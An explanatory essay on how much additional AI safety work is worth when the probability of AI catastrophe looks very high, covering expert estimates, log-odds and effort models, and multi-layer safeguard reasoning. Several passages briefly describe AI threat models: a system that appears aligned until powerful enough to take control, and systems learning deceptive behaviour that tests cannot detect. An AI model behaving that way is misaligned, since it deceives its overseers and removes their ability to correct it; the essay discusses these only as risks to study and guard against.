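# The marginal value of AI safety work when catastrophe looks almost certain

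## What a very high estimate of doom says, and who holds one

AI safety work is the research, engineering and political effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. Most people in the field think the worst outcomes are possible and avoidable, but a minority think they are close to certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has written about the danger for more than twenty years, advised his readers in 2022 to aim at "dying with dignity", because he no longer expected humanity to survive. Anyone deciding how to use a career or a budget then has to ask how much one more researcher would help if he is right, or has a fair chance of being right.

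*Doom* means that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. *P(doom)* is a person's probability that this will happen. Writers define doom differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices, but exclude a future in which AI systems govern and people still run their private lives. The wider definition above includes that future, so it gives a higher P(doom).

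In economics, the *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If survival is worth V and doom is worth nothing, a 5% chance of survival has an expected value of 0.05V, and an action that raises the chance to 5.1% adds 0.001V. *Marginal value* is the good that one more unit of effort does, given what everyone else is already doing. It can differ greatly from total value. A city would pay almost anything to keep its water supply, but one more litre is worth almost nothing to a resident with the tap running.

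P(doom) is the estimated probability of catastrophe, while the marginal value of safety work depends on how much more work would lower that probability. Suppose p(doom) is 95%, and a hundred extra researchers would bring it down to 90% in one situation but only to 94.99% in another. A forecaster would report the same p(doom) in both, but joining those researchers would be worth five hundred times as much in the first.

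A single p(doom) is also an average over ways the world might be. Someone who gives 50% may think we live in a *medium-risk world*, where survival and doom are both realistic possibilities (roughly 20% to 80%). Or she may think advanced AI is equally likely to be easy to make safe or nearly impossible to make safe. In the second case, she lives in a *high-doom world*, where the chance of doom is about 95% or more given the effort that people now expect. So the value of work in a high-doom world matters to many people whose overall p(doom) is moderate.

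### Estimates before and after the expected effort

When someone gives a p(doom) of 95%, they may mean "if nobody does anything special about it". They may also mean "after all the effort I expect". The first is a conditional estimate; the second is an all-things-considered one. The gap between them can be large. Call a serious response by companies and governments R. Then

P(doom) = P(R) × P(doom | R) + P(no R) × P(doom | no R).

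Suppose a forecaster thinks doom is 95% likely without a response and 40% likely with one, and that a response has a 30% chance of happening. Her overall estimate of doom is then 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 78.5%. She could truthfully tell an interviewer "95%", meaning the risk without a response, and still believe there is a 21.5% chance of survival. Another forecaster whose 95% already accounts for every response he expects puts the chance of survival at only 5%.

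Only the all-things-considered figure describes the margin that a new worker faces. Companies already employ safety teams and some governments may act, so her contribution is how much she raises the chance of survival beyond what that effort would achieve without her. A conditional figure takes as its baseline a world in which nobody acts. It makes the situation sound more hopeless than the speaker believes. It can also exaggerate the value of her work, since the drop from 95% to 40% comes from the whole response, much of which may happen without her. She can make the response more likely or more effective. In the invented example, raising the chance of R by one percentage point (an absolute change of 0.01 in probability) adds 0.55 of a percentage point to the chance of survival.

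Some well-known estimates are conditional. Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show *Doom Debates*, reportedly assumes no special policy response when he gives his p(doom). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that this assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a different condition, that somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

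Low estimates of doom can also rest on an unstated assumption. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or curb AI. If so, their low estimates would not be an argument against a ban.

The cleanest comparison of people's estimates with and without mitigations concerns catastrophe, a much lower bar than doom. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025, under business as usual and again with "pragmatic mitigations" in place. Catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, but only five with mitigations.

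A survey at a public event at Harvard asked more directly about doom, but its results are harder to interpret. The organisers took a question about extinction or severe disempowerment from a 2023 survey of AI researchers and added the word "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the added word, because the audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges instead of typing a number.

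### The spread of estimates

Named individuals' estimates of the probability of doom span nearly the whole range from zero to one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and a treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), collect older statements. More followed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of gambling with humanity's future, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* give some of the recent estimates.

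| Person | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | no definition or condition given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | above 95% | no definition or condition given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | no definition or condition given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
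| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | extinction, no date given | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" (2023) | *An International Agreement* |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | *An International Agreement* |
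| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Harford |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% "not unreasonable" | p(doom), no date given | Harford |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | below 0.01% | no definition or condition given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

Some others give estimates close to Yampolskiy's and Yudkowsky's. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has said more than 90%, and Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI, has said 90% or more. Soares, MIRI's president, gave no percentage in the Scripps News story *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, but called the death of literally everyone the most likely outcome. A single number can be hard to interpret. In 2024 Hinton put his own impression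 above 50% but his all-things-considered view at 10–20%, because other people he took seriously were less worried.

Surveys put the median estimate far lower. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people invited in error. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. Of the respondents, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts found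 its names.

People who work on the risk full time are more worried, which is unsurprising given that they chose that job. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in the field gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine gave 70% or higher, so a p(doom) of 95% is extreme even in this group. At the low end, Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast a less than 0.5% chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050.

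None of these numbers comes from a tested method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that they present guesses as measurements, and that policymakers should not treat them like ordinary forecasts. There is good evidence for part of that complaint. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but it changed by a factor of about 750,000 when they were asked for odds of one in some number. That is a strong reason not to rely on the difference between 95% and 99%, but a weaker reason to drop the question of how valuable safety work would be *if* the odds were that bad. A person can need an answer to that question while having only a vague view of how likely catastrophe is.

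### Why some people stand above 90%

The case for near-certain doom has three main parts. First, alignment (getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend) is hard, and it gets harder as systems improve, because people lose the ability to check a system's work once it surpasses them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by Hubinger, calls this the loss of "ground truth". Second, there may be only one try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody could fix the mistake if a system appeared aligned until it was powerful enough to take control, and then did so. Third, developers are racing. Each company or country expects that if it stops, another will carry on, so *An International Agreement* concludes that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

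Many people accept every part of this and still put the chance of doom far below 90%. Hubinger, for example, listed three ways in early 2024 that training could produce a misaligned system, and gave them 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25% chances of being catastrophic. The upper ends add up to 50%, and he has since cut the first estimate to 1–5%. He thinks the hard version of the problem is quite possible but that researchers haven't encountered it yet, so there is little evidence for or against it. Someone whose estimate is above 90% has to be confident that the problem is the hard version.

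Cappelen and colleagues' list of four routes to survival helps show how much confidence a very high estimate takes: technical limits stop AI from becoming dangerously powerful, humanity bans dangerous AI, powerful systems turn out to have goals that let humans live, or people reliably detect and disable any whose goals don't. Doom requires all four to fail, so p(doom) is the product of the chances that each fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances is 90%, p(doom) is about 66%. For p(doom) to reach 95%, those chances have to average nearly 99%.

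That may require less certainty than it seems to, because the failures need not be independent. A race undermines a ban, and it also leaves less time for alignment research and careful monitoring. If the ban has failed because of a race, the later routes are already less likely to work. Yudkowsky's side of the argument depends on links of this kind. Critics doubt that anyone could know the failures are so closely linked, and some reject such estimates altogether. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, for example, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof.

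### Three answers

People who take a very high p(doom) seriously have drawn three conclusions about the value of more AI safety work. Some conclude that it is nearly worthless because the outcome is almost settled, and that a person might do better to spend the remaining years on something else.

Others hold that adding one percentage point to the chance of survival is worth the same whatever the starting chance. Moving from 5% to 6% saves the world in one more case out of a hundred, just as moving from 50% to 51% does. If the future is very valuable, then an added one-in-a-hundred chance of reaching it is also very valuable.

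The remaining view is that effort should go where the odds are better, because a year of work raises the probability of survival more there. Its supporters can accept that every percentage point of survival probability is worth the same. They claim that a point takes more work to gain when the odds are low, which depends on how effort affects the probability at low odds.

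## How effort turns into a chance of survival when the odds are low

People who argue about what effort can achieve in a bad situation usually measure progress in odds instead of percentages. The *odds* of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of doom, so a 50% chance is odds of 1:1 and a 1% chance is odds of 1:99. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of that ratio. A *bit* is a doubling of the odds, such as from 1:99 to 2:99 or from 1:1 to 2:1.

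Call the probability of survival p and the log-odds L, using the natural logarithm. Then L = ln(p / (1 − p)), which rearranges to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). The slope of p against L is p(1 − p), so for a small shift

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × change in L.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a 50% chance of survival, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 1%. A small push that adds one percentage point at 50% therefore adds about a fifth of a point at 5% and a twenty-fifth of a point at 1%.

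The approximation is inaccurate for a whole bit, because the slope changes over a step that large. One bit doubles the odds, which raises p to exactly 2p / (1 + p).

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in points | Bits needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 0 |
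| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | already past it |

When the chance of survival is 1%, one bit (a doubling of the odds) adds about a seventeenth as many percentage points as it does at 50%. At 5%, where catastrophe is still very likely, it adds more than a quarter as many. Bits also add more as they accumulate. Starting from 1%, the first adds about one point and the fifth adds more than ten. But this only helps someone who can contribute several bits, or who expects more to arrive than are already included in the 1% estimate.

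Plotted against log-odds, the probability of survival forms an S-shaped curve, the *logistic success curve*, which is flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. The phrase comes from MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about computer security that Yudkowsky wrote in 2017. In it, Amber has invested in a company that builds trading drones, and its boss takes no interest in how somebody might trick the drones into handing over money. She asks Coral, a security expert, to give him tips, reasoning that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral answers that hard work doesn't add percentage points like that. If the odds against success are 1,000,000:1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1, and the chance would still round to 0.0%. If a project had a 15% chance, she says, it could make sense to look for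 ways to reach 30% or 80%.

A fivefold improvement in the odds, or 2.3 bits, would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to 47%. Coral's point about triage holds if her advice improves both projects' odds by the same number of bits, which Yudkowsky assumes in the dialogue. He later put humanity's chance of survival at the bottom of the curve, and in 2022 he proposed measuring progress there in bits of "dignity".

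### Why people who disagree about doom might agree about bits

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who rejects most of Yudkowsky's factual claims, liked the idea of valuing actions by log-odds, and in a reply to him gave a model in which it makes sense. Suppose alignment research has to reach some level of quality, T, before anyone can safely build a very powerful AI system. Nobody knows where this bar is, and nobody can predict exactly how good the research will turn out to be. Let m be its expected quality, and let the actual quality vary around m according to a logistic distribution, a bell-like shape with fairly thick tails, whose width is s. Then the chance of clearing the bar is

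p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)/s)),

and the log-odds are simply (m − T)/s. Raising m by one unit adds 1/s to the log-odds, wherever the bar is. An optimist and a pessimist can disagree completely about T and still agree about how many bits a piece of research is worth.

Christiano's example was a big success in understanding what an AI system knows, one that also made other theoretical problems look easier. He imagined that this might cut his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first change halves the risk and the second reduces it by about a hundredth, but they are similar in odds of survival. Christiano's estimate goes from 4:1 to 9:1, or 1.2 bits, and Yudkowsky's from 1:99 to 2:98, or 1.0 bits. Their disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how likely doom was to begin with, rather than how much the research helps.

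A reader asked what the logarithms added. He had never seen an estimate of success rigorous enough for the arithmetic to matter, and suspected that log-odds just put the question in more motivating units. Another reader compared the problem to two people trying to open a combination lock in the dark, unable to see how many dials it has. If they learn that the first digit is 3, they have made log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of progress. They can agree on that even if one thinks there are two dials left and the other thinks there are nine.

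The lock is a good reply to the question, but it also shows why agreeing on bits doesn't settle what to do. With three dials, learning the first digit raises the chance of guessing the combination in one try from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. With ten, the chance rises from one in ten billion to one in a billion. Whether the lock is worth an evening therefore depends on how many dials it has.

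### When the curve has another shape

Christiano's result requires the uncertainty to be logistic, and nobody has measured whether it is. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2020) looked for a reason to express extinction risk in log-odds and found mainly mathematical convenience. Log-odds stretch out the ends of the range, so that 1% and 0.1% are far apart, and they simplify the formulas for yes-or-no outcomes. Neither property makes them a realistic description of the world. Howes wanted a scale on which people should be willing to pay the same for every step, and he found no argument that log-odds provide one.

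The obvious alternative to logistic noise is the normal distribution, or bell curve, whose tails are much thinner. If both distributions have the same standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) and expected research quality is four standard deviations below the bar, the chance of success is about 0.07% with logistic noise and 0.003% with normal noise. A small improvement in quality also adds only about a tenth as many percentage points with normal noise as with logistic noise. At six standard deviations below the bar, it adds several thousand times fewer. If the field is that far short and luck follows a bell curve, ordinary progress adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

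But the result is different for someone who starts from a probability, because putting survival at 1% doesn't specify how far humanity is below the bar. With normal noise, 1% means being 2.3 standard deviations short, and a small improvement there adds about a fifteenth as many percentage points as it would at 50%. With logistic noise, it adds a twenty-fifth as many. So replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one makes a small improvement much less valuable for people who know that the bar is very far away, but slightly more valuable for people who only know that the odds are about 1%. The second result is more relevant to most people who expect doom, since their estimates are probabilities and nobody can measure research quality directly.

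### What each doubling of effort adds

Both models measure progress in terms of research quality, but people decide how to spend money and time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled effort directly in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considered one-off problems whose difficulty people don't know even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. In the model, a problem is solved once the effort spent on it reaches a threshold D, and any less achieves nothing.

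Since nobody knows D, the chance of success depends on how belief about D is spread out. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep uncertainty is that no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than 30% of the probability. As an approximation, he spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from a lowest plausible difficulty x to a highest y. After spending z in total,

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

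Suppose x is 100 researcher-years and y is 100 million, a range of six orders of magnitude. A thousand researcher-years then give a one-in-six chance of success, and ten thousand give one in three. Each doubling within this range adds five percentage points, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 10,000 to 20,000, so the curve is not S-shaped and being near 50% gives no advantage.

Each extra *year* adds less as the total grows, because it is a smaller part of a doubling. One more unit adds 1 / (z × ln(y/x)) to the chance of success, which is 0.007 of a percentage point at 1,000 researcher-years and a tenth of that at 10,000. The common shortcut of dividing the whole field's chance of success by the number of people in it therefore overstates the value of additional work. At 1,000 years, the average year has contributed 0.017 of a percentage point, more than twice what the next one will add.

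If the work so far has failed, and a success would have been noticed, the easy end of the range can be ruled out. The remaining probability then covers fewer orders of magnitude. After 1,000 fruitless years in the example, the next doubling has a 6% chance of succeeding instead of 5%. On this model, failure slightly raises the chance that the next attempt succeeds, because the model assumes a solution exists.

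Cotton-Barratt dropped that assumption in a reply to a reader. If the problem may be impossible, the value of the work has to be multiplied by the chance that the problem is solvable, so a doubling of effort worth five percentage points is worth half a point to someone who puts that chance at 10%. Failed attempts also make it less likely that a solution exists. Someone who starts out 25% confident that there is one should be only 10% confident after effort has covered two thirds of the plausible range without success.

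Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from single problems to whole research fields, where the expected benefits again grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) uses this to argue that problems differ less in difficulty than people suppose. Its baseline is a 10% chance of success from one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, for the same chance. With that increase, humanity could probably do better than 10% on most things that are possible at all, including a colony on Mars.

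Alignment may be an exception. The essay names three kinds of problem that can be highly intractable: those with returns so far from logarithmic that the next doubling of effort achieves unusually little, those with no solution, and those, like teleportation, that nobody knows how to attack. A commenter pointed out that MIRI sees no promising way to attack the core of alignment, which would put it in the third group. Others debated the case of a school pupil who has spent a hundred hours on a maths problem without progress. The essay's author thought another hundred hours would usually give her a better than 1% chance of solving it, because she might find a trick. The other side thought a chance below 1% was reasonable if she had tried every tool she knew and couldn't learn new ones. Alignment researchers can learn new tools, and AI systems may supply some, so the more hopeful view of the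 pupil seems to fit alignment better, though this doesn't help much if time runs out first.

People assume an even spread over orders of magnitude when they know nothing about a problem, and a little knowledge can overturn that assumption. Another commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* noted that going from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get a COVID vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped. Cotton-Barratt makes the general point that if a task includes a large, predictable chore, spending less than the chore costs can't succeed. He also admits that the even spread is never exactly right and works best in the middle of the range. A person who puts survival at 1% is probably near an edge, where the real curve tapers off, so she can't just assume that the five points apply to her case.

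### Low odds from neglect and low odds from difficulty

Part of the apparent conflict between these models, one of which penalises low odds while the other doesn't, comes from what is plotted on the horizontal axis. Suppose each doubling of effort adds one bit to the odds of success, doubling them, and let N be the number of people who would have an even chance of solving the problem. With E people at work, the odds of success are E:N and the chance is E / (E + N). This chance follows the logistic success curve when plotted against the logarithm of E, but when plotted against E itself it has no S shape and rises most steeply at the start.

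Suppose a problem needs 1,000 people working on it for a 50% chance of success, but has only 10. The chance of success is about 1%, and an eleventh person would add 0.1 percentage points. If 1,000 people were already working on it, one more would add 0.025 percentage points. In this example, an additional person does four times as much good when the chance of success is 1% as when it is 50%.

A problem that has 1,000 people and needs 99,000 also has a 1% chance of success, but one more person adds only 0.001 of a percentage point, a twenty-fifth of what she would add at even odds. The p(1 − p) penalty applies in full because the odds are low due to difficulty, not neglect.

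Someone who expects doom mainly because AI will arrive before more than a few people have worked on safety has a reason to join them. Yudkowsky also thinks far too few people work on the hard parts of the problem, which would make an extra person's work more valuable. But he is pessimistic mostly because he thinks the problem is very hard, so a newcomer who believes him should expect each year of work to raise the chance of survival less than if the main obstacle were a shortage of people.

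### One safeguard is enough, or everything has to go right

The discussion so far has treated survival as clearing a single threshold. In the four-layer model of Cappelen and colleagues, any one of a technical barrier, a ban, alignment or oversight is enough for survival. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster gets through only if there is a hole in every slice. The probability of doom is the product of the four layers' failure probabilities, so making one layer a percentage point more reliable lowers it by one percentage point multiplied by the other three failure probabilities.

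If each of the four layers fails 99% of the time, the other three all fail with probability 0.99³, so cutting one layer's failure rate by one percentage point lowers the probability of doom by 0.97 points. If each layer fails half the time, the same improvement lowers it by only 0.5³, or 0.125, points. Improving one layer helps more when the situation is more hopeless, because the other layers are less likely to have saved everyone anyway.

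However, a percentage point is much harder to gain on a layer that is very likely to fail. Raising a layer's chance of success from 1% to 2% takes one bit, while raising it from 50% to 51% takes about a seventeenth of a bit. It is therefore fairer to compare layers by giving each the same number of bits. The last row below adds a structure where survival requires two things together.

| Structure | Chance that each part succeeds | Chance of survival | Gain from one point on one part | Gain from one bit on one part |
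|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of four is enough | 1% | 3.9% | 0.97 points | 0.95 points |
| Any one of four is enough | 20% | 59% | 0.51 points | 6.8 points |
| Any one of four is enough | 50% | 94% | 0.125 points | 2.1 points |
| Both of two are needed | 10% | 1% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |

With four alternative layers, a bit is worth about seven times as much in the medium-risk world (second row) as in the high-doom world (first row). In the fairly safe world (third row), it is worth only about twice as much as in the high-doom world.

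Cappelen and colleagues imagine an "alignment fan" who gives four layers of safety different chances of working. She gives the technical barrier 10%, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, for a total risk of doom of 21.6%. Raising alignment's chance by one percentage point lowers that risk by 0.43 points, while doing the same for the ban lowers it by 0.27, so an added point does the most good in the layer that already works best. The difference disappears if she counts in halvings, since, as Howes notes, the total risk is a product and halving any layer's failure rate halves it. Which comparison she should use depends on whether adding a point or halving the failure rate takes about the same effort in every layer, and the model doesn't include effort.

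The calculation also assumes that people can improve one layer without affecting the others. Cappelen and colleagues give a counterexample. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans more powerful systems, and in 2040 one of them gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight has weakened the case for a ban. If each percentage point gained on oversight lowered the ban's chance of success by half a point, about half the benefit would vanish when each layer has a 1% chance of success. The size of this effect is a guess, and preventing a disaster in a city is very valuable in itself, but the effect is a reason to doubt that improving one layer would yield the full 0.97.

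Progress on one requirement adds much less to the chance of survival when everything has to go right. Suppose humanity needs both a working alignment method and an agreement that makes every developer use it, and each has an independent 10% chance. The chance of survival is then 1%, and raising one of the two chances by a percentage point adds only 0.1 points, because the other requirement still fails nine times out of ten. If either one were enough, the chance of survival would be 19%, and the same improvement would add 0.9 points. When both are needed, progress on both together adds more than the sum of the separate gains. Doubling one chance adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, while doubling both adds three.

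Log-odds also have their best claim to be a natural measure when survival is unlikely. Howes shows that when a probability is small and is the product of several factors, its log-odds are roughly the sum of the factors' logarithms. He was writing about extinction, but the same algebra applies to survival. Doubling the chance of meeting any one requirement for survival adds about one bit to the log-odds, however unlikely the others are.

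Real routes to survival combine the two structures. A ban is one layer among four, but it needs people to agree that AI is a threat, powerful actors to give up the profits, and rivals to stop racing. If each of these has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the ban has a 0.8% chance. Oversight has to work repeatedly, because Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival over a few thousand years. A 1% annual risk leaves a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand years. Halving that risk raises the chance more than 150-fold, but only to about 0.7%, whereas halving an annual risk of 0.1% raises it from 37% to 61%. Howes makes a similar comparison in expected years of survival. Permanently halving an annual extinction risk of 50% adds two years, while halving a risk of 1% adds a hundred.

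Doom is *overdetermined* when it would happen for several independent reasons, so removing one changes little. If survival requires an alignment method, a company willing to use it and rivals willing to wait, and each independently has a 10% chance, the chance of survival is 0.1%. A complete solution to alignment would raise that to 1%. In the four-layer model, by contrast, a complete solution to alignment would end the danger even if the other three layers gave no protection.

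## Whether to work on the likely hopeless worlds or the unlikely hopeful ones

Nobody knows how hard alignment will turn out to be, or which safeguards will hold if it fails. A person choosing what to work on therefore has to average over the worlds she might be in. Her *credence* in a world, c, is her probability that it is the real one. If g is the amount by which her work would raise the chance of survival in that world, then

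total gain = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + c₃g₃ + …

with one term for each world. Work can score well by helping a little in a world that is probably real, or by helping a lot in one that probably isn't.

Suppose she gives 90% credence to hopeless worlds, where survival has a 0.1% chance, and 10% to medium-risk worlds, where it has a 50% chance. Her overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.1%. In the hopeless worlds, one bit of progress raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, which adds 0.09 percentage points to her overall chance. In the medium-risk worlds, it raises the chance from 50% to 66.7%, which adds 1.67 points even though she thinks those worlds are unlikely. The total gain is about 1.8 points. If she believed survival had a 5.1% chance in every world, the same bit would add 4.6 points.

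Her p(doom) would be 94.9% either way. The table gives four sets of beliefs that all produce this figure.

| Belief about the chance of survival | Gain from one bit |
|---|---|
| 5.1% in every world | 4.6 points |
| 1% (with 80% credence) or 21.5% (with 20%) | 3.6 points |
| 0.1% (with 90% credence) or 50% (with 10%) | 1.8 points |
| 0% (with 94.9% credence) or 100% (with 5.1%) | 0 |

The gain shrinks as the possible chances of survival move apart. For a small push, it is proportional to the average of p(1 − p) over all the worlds, which equals m(1 − m) − v, where m is the overall chance of survival and v is the variance of p (its average squared distance from m). With m at 5.1%, m(1 − m) is 0.048. In the third row v is 0.022, so a small push gains only about half of what it would if every world had the same chance of survival. In the last row v equals m(1 − m), so a small push gains nothing.

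Safety work can therefore help less when p(doom) is moderate than when it is extreme. If a person's p(doom) is 50% because she thinks survival is either 99% or 1% likely, one bit adds 0.7 percentage points to her chance of survival, less than half of what it adds for the pessimist in the third row.

### When the outcome is already settled

In the last row, the outcome is settled, but people don't know which way. Nate Soares wrote in a 2024 exchange that physics has probably overdetermined the outcome one way or the other, but that people can't yet tell which because they don't know how the public will respond to argument or how governments will respond to the public. He tentatively guessed that if Earth is doomed, saving it would now require more than 75 quantum events, each like a coin flip, to turn out differently. The chance of a rescue by luck would then be less than 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about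 1 in 4 × 10²².

His critics asked why, in that case, he worked on AI safety instead of paying for malaria bednets. A researcher might happen to lose a month to illness, or an attack on Taiwan might halt chip development. If chance events like these can barely change the probability of survival, another year of his work can't change it much either.

Soares replied that a fixed outcome can still depend on what people choose, and that his choices matter because they affect the chance of survival in some worlds. He said he is motivated by the worlds where Earth only *looks* beyond saving. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it means setting aside the worlds that really are settled. Those worlds add almost nothing to the expected value of safety work, however likely they are, so a person who is 95% sure of doom should choose her work by its effect in the worlds where she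 could change the outcome.

### The case for the medium-risk worlds

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies similar reasoning to a company's research programme. It describes an optimistic scenario, in which existing methods are already nearly good enough and catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. In an intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In a pessimistic scenario, nobody can solve the safety problem, so very advanced AI should not be built. The company expected its safety research to achieve the most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic one, it would collect evidence of the danger and warn others.

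Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the reasoning in an online discussion soon afterwards. Speaking for himself, he said that views inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread across the possibilities, and that even a 33% chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying. But he thought researchers could easily "grab probability mass" in relatively optimistic worlds, for example by raising the chance of things going well from 20% to 30%. He called this the most efficient option at the current margin.

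Later in the same comment, Olah calls these worlds "medium difficulty", which fits his example better, since a world with a 20% chance of going well isn't optimistic by Anthropic's definition. Going from 20% to 30% raises the log-odds by about 0.8 bits. If such worlds get a third of the credence, that adds 3.3 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. The same 0.8 bits in worlds that start at 0.1%, also with a third of the credence, would add 0.02 points.

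Olah also argued that work on easier worlds helps people find out whether they are in a harder one. Anthropic had started with the simplest methods, first prompting and then fine-tuning, and planned to move on to more sophisticated ones. In many pessimistic scenarios, simple safety methods appear to work but later fail subtly or suddenly, and nobody can study those failures until the methods exist. His main aim for the pessimistic scenarios was just to recognise them, which is why Anthropic was betting on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on tests for deception.

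A more recent, unofficial view from inside the company puts more weight on difficult worlds. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted in late 2025 from a document for his colleagues, Hubinger uses a chart by Olah that compares alignment with well-known problems. From easiest to hardest, its levels include a trivial problem, the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in computer science. Hubinger would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. He thinks it is still very possible that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme, but doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP.

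Hubinger wants people to work on the hard parts of alignment now. He supports handing much of the research to AI systems later, but someone has to align those systems first, and an AI race might leave too little time to do it. His argument still favours worlds in which effort can succeed, even if success is as difficult as the Apollo programme's Moon landing.

Some policy writers call the scenarios in which human choices matter most *affectable worlds*. One version of the argument for focusing on them starts from five views of how hard alignment is. On the most optimistic view, intelligent systems become good on their own. On the second, market incentives are enough, and on the third, they are enough when combined with ordinary concern about safety. On the fourth, alignment is "tractable", meaning that it needs special effort, which would probably work. On the fifth, catastrophe is likely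 unless governments radically restrict AI development. Under this argument, each world is weighted by its probability multiplied by the value and the tractability of the best action in it. The tractable worlds should therefore get most of the attention, even from someone who thinks their probability is well below 50%.

That conclusion is partly built into the categories, since a tractable world is by definition one where effort works. Using the argument requires some idea of what such a world would look like. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes a scale whose easy end is a world where training on human feedback just selects among the kinds of writer that a language model can imitate, and the model picks up goals that fit common sense. At the hard end, systems change so quickly and unpredictably that old safety methods stop working, and they learn deceptive behaviour that no test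 can distinguish from good behaviour.

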